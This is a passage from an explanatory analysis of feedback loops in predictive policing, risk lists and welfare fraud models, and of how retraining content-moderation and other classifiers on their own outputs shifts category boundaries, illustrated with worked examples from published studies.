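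The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two pairs of neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. They used estimates of local drug use as the true crime rates and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols in each pair converged on the neighbourhood with more crime, though it should have received only 57% of them in one pair and 61% in the other.

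The feedback loop changes where police believe crime happens, and so which places they treat as dangerous, but it doesn't change the definition of crime.

### Crimes that residents report

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn by giving discovered crimes a weight *w_d* and reported crimes a weight *w_r*, which sum to 1. Visiting officers discover crime at rates *d_A* and *d_B* in areas A and B, and residents report it at rates *r_A* and *r_B*.

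If *x* is A's long-run share of the balls, A gains on average *w_r r_A* a day from residents' reports and *x w_d d_A* from patrols. B gains *w_r r_B* and (1 − *x*) *w_d d_B*. The share stops moving when A's part of the new balls equals *x*, which gives a quadratic equation with the solution

*x* = *ν* − √(*ν*² − *w_r r_A* / Δ)

where Δ = *w_d*(*d_B* − *d_A*) and *ν* = ½ + *w_r*(*r_A* + *r_B*) / (2Δ).

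For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose discovered crimes carry 90% of the weight and residents report crime at the true rates. Then Δ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and *ν* is 0.5 + 0.021/0.018 = 1.667. The fraction under the root is 0.01/0.009 = 1.111, so *x* is 1.667 − √(2.778 − 1.111), or about 0.376.

| Weight on discovered crimes | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (the true share) |
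| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

With equal weights, the error is only about one percentage point. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reported crimes reduce the feedback without removing it, but the table also shows how much of the damage these reports prevent. The error grows with the gap between the areas. In the Oakland pairing where the busier neighbourhood should have received 57% of patrols, the same formula with equal weights gives it about 60%.

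The runaway result therefore matters most for offences that police learn about mainly by looking for them, such as drug possession, where nobody involved is likely to call the police. It matters less for burglary, because the victim usually knows about it and often needs a police report to claim insurance.

### Discounting finds from places that police visit often

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police make 90% of their visits to area A and 10% to area B, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

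Suppose there are 1,000 visits, with the same 10% and 11% rates. The 900 visits to A uncover 90 crimes, and the system keeps 9 of them on average. The 100 visits to B uncover 11, and it keeps 9.9 on average. The kept records are in the true ratio of 10 to 11, instead of the 90 to 11 they would show without the correction. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because those reports don't depend on where the officer went.

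The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it to software it cannot inspect. Ensign and colleagues tried it on the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American suppliers. They ran 300 simulated years, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of crime. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true shares, while the corrected ones moved around the true shares, though still with a lot of noise.

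Some noise is inevitable because the correction discards most of the data, about 82 of 101 records in the example above. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from areas police visit more often, as survey statisticians have long done with unequal samples. Neither method helps if police stop visiting an area altogether, because there are then no finds to count. Some patrols therefore have to go where the forecast doesn't send them.

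A more serious weakness is the assumption that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in A because they expect trouble there, they will find more crimes per visit, and the correction will count the extra finds as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once discovery or reporting rates no longer reflect the true crime rates.

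### The Oakland drug simulation

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), an earlier study that did much to start the debate. It compared a map of drug arrests by the Oakland police in 2010 with a map of the city's estimated drug users, which Lum and Isaac calculated by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population with the same make-up as Oakland's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

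They then gave the police records to PredPol's algorithm and had it choose where to send extra patrols on each day of 2011. It mostly chose places where police had already been making arrests. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity came from the one-sided police records rather than from feedback, since the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

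To test the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a further simulation in which they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in later training data. The algorithm predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond if patrols turned up more crime, not whether they do or how much more they find.

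PredPol objected that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study used no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Another criticism was that people may not use or buy drugs where they live. HRDAG, a human-rights research group, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. HRDAG adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use map, because finding extra incidents in targeted places would make even a perfectly representative record unrepresentative.

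That reply is correct about the mechanism, but PredPol's objection is still a good one because it concerns how much weight the software gives to crimes that police discover themselves. If a force trains its software only on burglaries that residents report, that weight is close to zero.

### When residents report crime at different rates

Data on reported crime also have problems, which *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied using a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, in the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

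Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match these rates. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the simulated data, once with all crimes and once with only the reported ones. Each day the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. They repeated the procedure 50 times.

The model given data on every crime assigned each district about the right number of hot spots. The model given only reported crimes shifted hot spots towards districts where people report more. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, and on average it received only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, received 126.1%. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe had to have 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model picked it.

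In effect, the threshold for a hot spot depended on the district. Feedback didn't cause this bias either, because simulated patrols didn't affect the records and the bias was present from the first day of predictions. But the bias undermines the reassurance in Ensign's formula, where reported crimes steady the system because residents report at the true rates. If two areas had the same amount of crime but reporting rates of 28% and 13%, a system that relied entirely on reports would send 68% of its patrols to the first.

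Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate only partly fixed the problem. The predicted number of hot spots per district became more accurate, but the model often put them in the wrong squares within the district, because a district-wide rate doesn't show on which streets crimes went unreported. Few police forces know even the district-wide rates.

The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues describe, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. A model trained on reports could therefore send too many patrols to some poor or minority areas and too few to others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates systems for Baltimore, and its limitations section warns that the direction of bias could reverse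 over longer runs. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find places whose reporting looks unusual. A police force could use this comparison to decide where to investigate, but not to measure how much crime is missing from the records.

### Evidence from real patrols

The simulations assume that software changes what police do and what they find. Los Angeles tested this in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the arrests. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random, and the officers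 didn't know which.

The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower on algorithm days. Boxes chosen by the algorithm had roughly twice as many arrests as those chosen by analysts, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's success in picking places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on analyst days.

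Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, whose method the trial tested, but they are careful about what the results mean. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts' maps already led to unfair arrests, equally unfair arrests under the algorithm would count as no difference. The data also left out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Because the method changed from day to day, crimes that police found on algorithm days entered the same records that analysts consulted on the other days. A loop that built up over months would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. The software used only data on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and most of those records come from public reports. The trial is good evidence that this kind of system did not make arrests much more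 racially skewed than existing practice did. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes also shows what could happen if a force trained the software on arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism might be justified in that case.

A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that patrols need not produce many arrests. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a programme that targeted serious violent crime, partly because reports of it depend less on whether police are present. According to Akpinar and colleagues' summary, such crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols. So few arrests could hardly have distorted the next forecast. Ensign's urn model leaves out deterrence, but if the patrols deterred crime, they would also have lowered the forecast for the places they covered, which would gradually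 have stopped being hot spots.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

When software ranks people instead of places, the category can change, because "likely to be involved in violence" has a less settled definition than burglary. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its first Strategic Subject List. One was probably Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record. A police commander visited him unannounced later that year and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he was one of about 400 people on what the department called its "heat list".

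The first version of the model estimated a person's risk of being murdered. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation, explains that the model counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, as well as links one step further away. Police staff then reviewed the results and chose the names. The department described these people to district commanders as "persons of interest" but gave little guidance about what to do. In 10 of the 22 districts, commanders simply told officers to make contact with people on the list if they noticed them.

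Saunders and colleagues matched the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it and followed both groups for a year. Being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. But people on the list had more recorded contact with police and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Only 9 people on the list were arrested for shootings, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Its cause is also unclear. If extra police contact had led to the arrests, people with more contact should account for most of the difference, but they didn't. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Officers had come to use a list of likely victims as a list of likely offenders. The software had not made that change, and Saunders and colleagues criticised it for failing to separate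 people who posed a threat from people who were in danger.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that some of those arrests may have solved real crimes, and they found no convincing evidence that the list had caused more shootings. But for 4 of the 9 people, they couldn't tell whether the shooting happened before or after the list was created.

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a risk score, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). This figure counts everyone with a score, whereas the 426 were people whom police had picked for attention from a much larger group with scores, so the two figures don't show that the list grew almost a thousandfold. By then the model scored anyone arrested at least once in the four years before the calculation, even for a minor, non-violent offence. Gunshot victims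 whom police had never arrested got no score, because the department had no identifying number for them.

The Inspector General most clearly documents growth in what the scores were used for and what officers took them to mean. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. Every sworn officer could look them up, and the department shared them with the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. In the department's own data, 16.3% were listed as confirmed gang members.

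These beliefs could easily have fed back into the scores, because several of the model's inputs were records of arrests, whether or not they led to convictions. Someone whom police visited because of a score could also face harsher charges after a later arrest. But for much of the programme's life, new arrests couldn't raise the scores, because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble also kept their old scores.

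The department ended the programme in November 2019. The last version of the model had already dropped gang membership as an input, which had been of little use in predicting who would be involved in a shooting. A press analysis reproduced in the AI Incident Database suggests this may have been because the label covered too many people, nearly 65,000.

### London's gang database

London's Gangs Violence Matrix relied more on officers' judgement. The Metropolitan Police began it after the 2011 riots to identify gang members who were likely to commit violence or suffer it. The force required reliable intelligence from more than one source before adding someone. It defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who engage in crime and violence, and who "see themselves (and are seen by others)" as a group. The last criterion gave observers considerable influence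 over who belonged. Each person then received a red, amber or green rating according to risk.

When Britain's data protection regulator investigated the database in 2018, 64% of the people on it had a green rating, the lowest, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*. Some had a score of zero. The regulator concluded that the database had a valid purpose but that the police were using it unlawfully. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the database didn't properly distinguish victims from offenders and that police shared it too widely. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people whom the force had already removed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*.

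Informal lists matter because the size of any list depends on removals as much as additions. Suppose a police force adds 500 people a year and removes 10% of those listed. The list settles at 5,000 people, since 10% of 5,000 is 500. If busy officers start removing only 5% a year, it grows to 10,000, even though the standard for adding someone hasn't changed. If nobody is really removed, the list keeps growing.

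This list shrank under outside pressure. Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention of Met gangs matrix* reports that it fell by 31%, to 2,676 people, after a review commissioned by the mayor. The review had told police to reconsider people with a green rating, especially children and those who scored zero. In 2022, facing a court case, police removed more than 1,100 others, nearly two-thirds of those remaining, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. These removals are strong evidence that the category had become wider than police could defend, though a force under legal threat may also remove some people who fit the definition.

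The Metropolitan Police argued that the database saved lives. In a group of 7,000 people who had been on it, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police added them, fell sharply once they were listed, and kept falling after they were removed. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that being listed simply leads to more and more convictions, but it is also weak evidence that the database worked. Police tend to list people at the worst point in their lives, when almost any later period would look better, and most young offenders commit fewer crimes as they get older. To separate these effects from the database's, the force would have needed a comparison group like RAND's.

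### Current British programmes

The Matrix closed on 13 February 2024. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on violence instead of gang membership. The Metropolitan Police's *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals* presents this change as a way to concentrate limited resources. The change of target category was deliberate and in some ways good, because an outsider can check a recorded offence more easily than an officer's impression of who belongs to a gang. Ffrench and Whitfield, who criticise both systems, accept that the new one is more systematic, that people stay on it for a limited time, and that police don't share it with other agencies.

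They also object that it remains racially discriminatory. The list had 1,413 people on it in spring 2024, according to figures the Metropolitan Police released under freedom-of-information law. Of these, 942, or 67%, were black and 413 were under 18. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were black. The gap alone doesn't show whether the list reflects differences in violence, in policing or in both. A list based on recorded offences depends on whose offences police record, as the Oakland drug maps illustrate.

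National government has shown interest in both kinds of prediction. In 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people might commit murder. The ministry described it as research and said it used data only on people with convictions, which Statewatch disputed. That August the government announced plans for a map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would forecast where crimes such as knife attacks are likely to happen. The research on places suggests that the choice of input data will matter greatly for such a map. Hospital records of stabbings would be much safer training data than police records of knives found in searches.

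### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the category of fraud widened. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs, and parents must pay the rest. For years the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of their share, or whose paperwork was incomplete, could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee described the consequences in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The authority had treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many lost their savings or their homes. The government resigned in January 2021.

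From 2013 the tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewing a high-scoring application could not see why the model had picked it. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

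The model flagged applications likely to contain errors, and officials and the law then treated many errors almost like fraud. In an invented example, the model flags 1,000 applications, of which 300 contain a mistake and 15 are fraudulent. Its precision is 30% for mistakes, which might be reasonable for deciding whom to check. But if officials respond to mistakes as if they were fraud, the relevant precision is 1.5%, even though the model has not changed.

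The label's consequences also made it harder to escape. When the authority decided that a debt was due to intent or gross negligence, it refused the parent an ordinary repayment plan. A family that then fell behind looked even less reliable. Closer checks on some groups could also turn up more mistakes among them, which would train the model to select those groups again. Public evidence doesn't show how large this last effect was.

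Much of the Dutch case was policy rather than drift. Politicians had demanded a hard line after a highly publicised fraud in 2013, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. But probably no one had decided that a parent with a missing signature was a fraudster. Such parents were treated as fraudsters because of a strict repayment rule, a broad search for errors and a presumption of bad faith, which different people had introduced for different reasons.

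### How a label changes what happens next

A label put on a person can confirm itself in two ways. The person may behave differently because of it, so that it becomes more accurate. Or other people may treat the person differently, so that the label looks more accurate even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

*Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (Liberman, Kirk and Kim, 2014) separated the effect of a first arrest on offending from its effect on later arrests by comparing official arrest records with data on offending from a long-running study of young people in Chicago. Of 1,249 participants, 58 were arrested for the first time during the study period. The researchers matched 43 of them to 126 others who had similar personal histories, families, friends and neighbourhoods but no arrest. A first arrest increased both later offending and later arrests. The effect on later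 arrests was substantially larger, and most of it did not come from the extra offending.

With 43 arrested youths, the estimates can't be precise, and matching can't rule out differences the study didn't measure. Still, the finding is important for any system that learns from arrests. Suppose two teenagers each commit 10 minor offences a year. Police catch the first 10% of the time and the second, whom they watch because of an earlier arrest, 30% of the time. The first teenager's record grows by 1 arrest and the second's by 3. A model trained on those records would rate the second teenager as three times as dangerous, and next year's arrests would seem to confirm the rating.

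There is also evidence that police contact changes behaviour. *The unintended consequences of being stopped or arrested* found that young people whom police had stopped or arrested later reported more delinquency than those with no police contact. Weaker ties to school and family, delinquent friends and a changed view of themselves explained part of the difference. The effect may not last. *Does it Take a School?*, a study of South Korean teenagers, found that violent delinquency was higher among those who had been arrested in the first two years after the arrest but not in the third, and that arrest did not harm their education.

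An arrest is much more dramatic than a score in a database, and people who don't know about their score can't change their self-image because of it. Secret lists should therefore affect people mainly through how officials treat them. RAND's results fit this reasonably well. People on Chicago's list had more contact with police and more arrests for shootings, but were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

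### What European law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

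This ban targets the step from "resembles offenders" to "is a suspect", and it would stop a police force from acting on a score alone. The word "solely" leaves room for argument. Staff in Chicago reviewed the first list and changed some of the names, and a force could claim that a similar review takes its system outside the ban. A court's decision would probably depend on how often the reviewers rejected the software's proposals and what facts they had besides the score.

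Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, according to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, so most of the systems that Ensign, Akpinar and Brantingham studied would remain legal. A model that helps authorities grant or reclaim benefits, as the Dutch one did, counts as high-risk. The Act allows such systems but requires their makers and users to manage risks, check data quality and provide human oversight. The ban does not bind the Metropolitan Police, because Britain is outside the EU. Even if it did, it would not cover a list that officers compile by hand from their own intelligence, as they largely did with the Gangs Violence Matrix.

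## What retraining on past decisions does to the boundary

Predictive policing software learns from records that the patrols it directs help create. A moderation system can have an even shorter feedback loop. The model flags some posts, the company stores those flags as labels, and the next model learns from them without anyone having to find new evidence.

### How a precaution becomes a label

A flag depends on both the model's score and the threshold, but a stored flag doesn't show which of the two produced it. Suppose human reviewers count 20% of jokes about a recent bombing as violations. The model can't distinguish the violations from the other jokes, so it correctly gives every such joke a score of 0.20. The platform's owner thinks missing a violation is 9 times as harmful as a wrong flag, so has set the threshold at 0.10. The system therefore flags all the jokes, and the owner accepts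 that 80% of those flags are wrong.

The company then trains a new model on data in which nine labels out of ten are the old model's flags and one comes from a human. Among the jokes, the share labelled as violations is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20%, or 92%, so the new model gives them a score of 0.92. When the owner decides that the crisis is over and raises the threshold to 0.50, the system still flags every joke. Without training on the old model's flags, the higher threshold would have let them all through. Any temporary measure, such as Meta's lowered thresholds of October 2023, could keep affecting what gets flagged after it ends if its flags went into training data unreviewed.

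The same loop can narrow a category. If the threshold had been 0.50 from the start, the old model would have flagged none of the jokes, and only 2% of them would have been labelled "violation". The new model would then have missed even more of the bad ones at any lower threshold. Retraining pushes ambiguous cases further towards the side of the boundary they were already on.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the problem using photographs of female health workers. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the photographs give no clue to which is which. A model that always picks the likelier label calls all of them nurses. If people post its labels online and a later model learns from them, the doctors gradually disappear from the data. A model that labeled a random two-thirds of the women as nurses would keep the proportions right but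 be less accurate (56% instead of 67%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that distorts the data.

A platform doesn't have to delete a random fifth of ambiguous jokes, which nobody would want, because the label it stores for training can differ from the action it takes. It could flag all the jokes and still record the original score of 0.20. It could also keep the model's output out of the training data. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google's researchers took a step in that direction when they began watermarking their translation system's output because they feared the system would learn from its own translations.

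### A limit on accumulated bias

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far this process can go. Their loop starts with a set of human-labelled examples. In each round people add *m* new examples with human labels, the current model labels another *k*, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far. Bias here means the gap between the model's output and the human labels on some chosen measure, such as the share of posts flagged. Let *d* be the most that one round of training can add to the bias already in the data. Then, however many rounds there are, the total bias is at most

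*d* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

Suppose *d* is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels in each round, the limit is 2 × 10,000/1,000, or 20 points. With equal numbers of each, the limit is 4 points.

A simplified version shows where the limit comes from. Assume that each model learns only from the newest round of data, that a tenth of the labels are human and unbiased, and that the rest carry the full bias *b* of the previous model. The data then have a bias of 0.9*b*, and training adds up to 2 points:

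*b*′ = 0.9*b* + 2

The first model, trained on human labels alone, has a bias of 2. The next four have biases of 3.8, 5.42, 6.88 and 8.19. Each increase is smaller than the last because training adds 2 points every time, while the human labels remove a tenth of a growing bias. The bias *b* levels off at 20, where 0.1*b* = 2. In general, it levels off when *b* times the human share of the labels, *m*/(*m* + *k*), equals *d*, which gives the formula above.

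In the simplified version, the seventh model is already more than halfway to the limit. Keeping all the old data makes the bias grow much more slowly. If the pool starts with 50,000 human labels and grows by the same 10,000 a round, the bias after ten rounds of retraining is about 3.8 points, compared with 13.7 in the simplified version. The limit is still 20 points, but getting halfway there would take about 1,940 rounds, or about 37 years of weekly retraining.

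Few companies would want to keep every old post, though, because a model learns little about new slang from them. Discarding them helps the model keep up, but it also removes the original human labels that limited the bias.

The formula also assumes that the human labels are independent of the model. If half of the 1,000 labels that reviewers give in each round just repeat the model's suggestion, *m* is actually 500 and *k* is 9,500, and the limit doubles to 40 points. A company could easily overlook this, because its records would still show 1,000 human decisions.

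### Dogs, gender and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested repeated retraining on data that included a model's own outputs, using three tasks. In the first, a model sorted small pictures into ten classes, and half of the pictures showed dogs. They measured bias as the change in the share of pictures the model labeled as dogs. Over 90 rounds, the pool grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it supplied half, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. Accuracy improved because the model had more data, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift toward "dog", though that shift was small.

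The second task was much less stable. A model predicted people's activity and gender from photographs. For a group of activities in which 70% of the human labels were "female", the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. With an initial bias of 20 points, the formula allows a total bias of 100 points in the first case and 40 in the second. Both would take the share past 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit here. For activities in which men predominated, the predictions became more male. Most of the bias arose before any feedback, since the first model accounts for 20 of the 27 points reached in the 80% case.

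In the third task, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences from the web, many of them toxic, and learned from its own completions. When it drew words roughly in proportion to their probability, the share of toxic completions was 14.5% both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the share fell to 11.5%, further from the 23% in the human text. The search method also raised the average number of quotation marks per completion from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allowed. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated *d* from the first model, but later rounds could add more than that.

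They then trained the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples and so reproduced their proportions more closely. The final average dropped to 0.8 quotation marks. But the model became far worse at predicting text it hadn't seen, so this is more a test of the explanation than a practical remedy.

The dog and gender tasks suggest that feedback does the most harm when cases are ambiguous, as they often are in categories such as "misinformation". However, none of the three tasks involved moderation, and the pictures and prompts never changed in response to the model.

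### When predictions change what happens

People respond to models in practice. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and ask what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the resulting data.

If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, retraining picks the next settings to minimise the error on D(θ). A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable model if

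ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. In the training objective, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the proof requires that the data not react too strongly to the model. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least about a thousand, but if it is 0.9, up to about a third of the distance can remain. The proof also needs an error function shaped like a single smooth bowl, which neural networks generally don't have.

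If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A spam filter could behave a little like this. A strict filter drives spammers away, the company retrains it on data with hardly any spam, the new filter is lax, and the spammers return. An observer who arrived during the strict phase would think the category was widening.

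A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never contradict it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining once, but to show that it is the best available, the developer must know how the world would respond to every alternative.

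Even the best model in this sense may be undesirable. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. To apply this to people, suppose members of one group have a 70% chance of some outcome if nobody makes predictions, and each extra point of predicted risk above 50% raises the true risk by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which matches the resulting true rate. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83%, and the true rate becomes 77%. Overstating the risk reduces the average error because it makes people's outcomes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish this "steering" from learning. If an owner judged a system only by its accuracy, the system could improve its score by making the people it flags more likely to do what it predicts.

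### The right ranking with the wrong boundary

These results cover only models with a modest influence on their data. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can also work when the influence is strong. For this to happen, part of the outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, must not depend on the model, and the developer must use suitable regularisation, which here means a penalty on large scores.

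To apply this to moderation, imagine reviewers who rate how severe each post is while looking at the current model's score for it. A post has a true severity *s*, and on average the reviewers' rating is

*as* + *c* × (current score)

where *a* is the strength of the stable signal and *c* is the strength of the feedback. The next model learns to predict this rating, with a penalty of strength λ. Hardt's formula for the next score is then

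(*as* + *c* × current score) / (1 + λ)

and repeated retraining converges, as long as *c* is between zero and 1 + λ, to

*as* / (1 + λ − *c*)

Every post's final score is its true severity multiplied by the same number, so the ranking is correct even if feedback is much stronger than the signal. If *c* is 2, for example, scores grow without limit when there is no penalty, but any penalty λ above 1 makes them settle in the right order. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute scores.

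With a fixed threshold, whether a post is flagged depends on its absolute score. The figures here are illustrative, calculated from Hardt's formula rather than measured in a real system. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *c* is 0.9, and the system flags posts that score 0.50 or more. A post with a true severity of 0.20 starts with the correct score. With no penalty, the first retraining raises its score to 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.24, the second to 0.276, and the fourteenth to just over 0.50. With further retraining, the score approaches 0.06/0.1, or 0.60.

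| True severity | Final score, no penalty | Final score, λ = 0.2 | Final score, λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

All three columns rank the posts correctly. In the first, the system flags everything with a true severity above about 0.17, though the threshold is still 0.50. With λ at 0.2, the scores match the true severities and the boundary stays where the owner put it. With λ at 1.8, which is twice the feedback strength and a setting Hardt suggests to guarantee convergence, the system flags none of the posts in the table. The same retraining procedure can therefore widen a category, preserve it or almost eliminate it, depending on λ, which engineers may have chosen for other reasons.

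The boundary stays fixed only if λ equals *a* + *c* − 1, so an owner would have to know both strengths to set λ correctly. Hardt shows how to recover *c* from three successive models. In the example, the score goes from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.276. The second change is 0.9 times the first, so *c* is 0.9. The owner can also calculate from these scores that the product *as* is 0.06, but can't tell whether this comes from a weak signal about a severe post or a strong signal about a mild one. To find out, the owner needs ratings from people who haven't seen the model's score.

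An owner could avoid the problem by flagging a fixed share of posts, such as the top 1%, since that depends only on the ranking. Hardt proves that if the system rescales its scores to a fixed overall size after each round, the ranking becomes correct under positive feedback of any strength, though slowly when feedback is much stronger than the signal. But if true violations fall from 1% of posts to 0.1%, at least nine in ten flags will be wrong in a system that still flags 1%.

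The ranking itself is safe only if feedback is equally strong for every post. Suppose reviewers rely heavily on the model for posts in a dialect they barely understand, so that *c* is 0.9 there and 0.5 elsewhere. With no penalty, a dialect post with a true severity of 0.20 ends at 0.60, while an ordinary post with a true severity of 0.40 ends at 0.24. The milder post now ranks higher and is the only one the system flags. Hardt's paper includes a formula for such uneven feedback and acknowledges that the stable scores may no longer align with the signal.

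Hardt also applies the idea to language models that learn from a mixture of human and generated text. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text, the gap between the model and the human data shrinks by a tenth every round and eventually disappears. Taori and Hashimoto's limit for the same mixture was ten times *d*. The results differ because Hardt assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, which sets *d* to zero in the simplified recursion. This leaves *b*′ = 0.9*b*, which removes any initial bias. Human labels can therefore correct an old mistake completely, but can only limit one that training repeats every round.

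### Classifiers that nobody retrains

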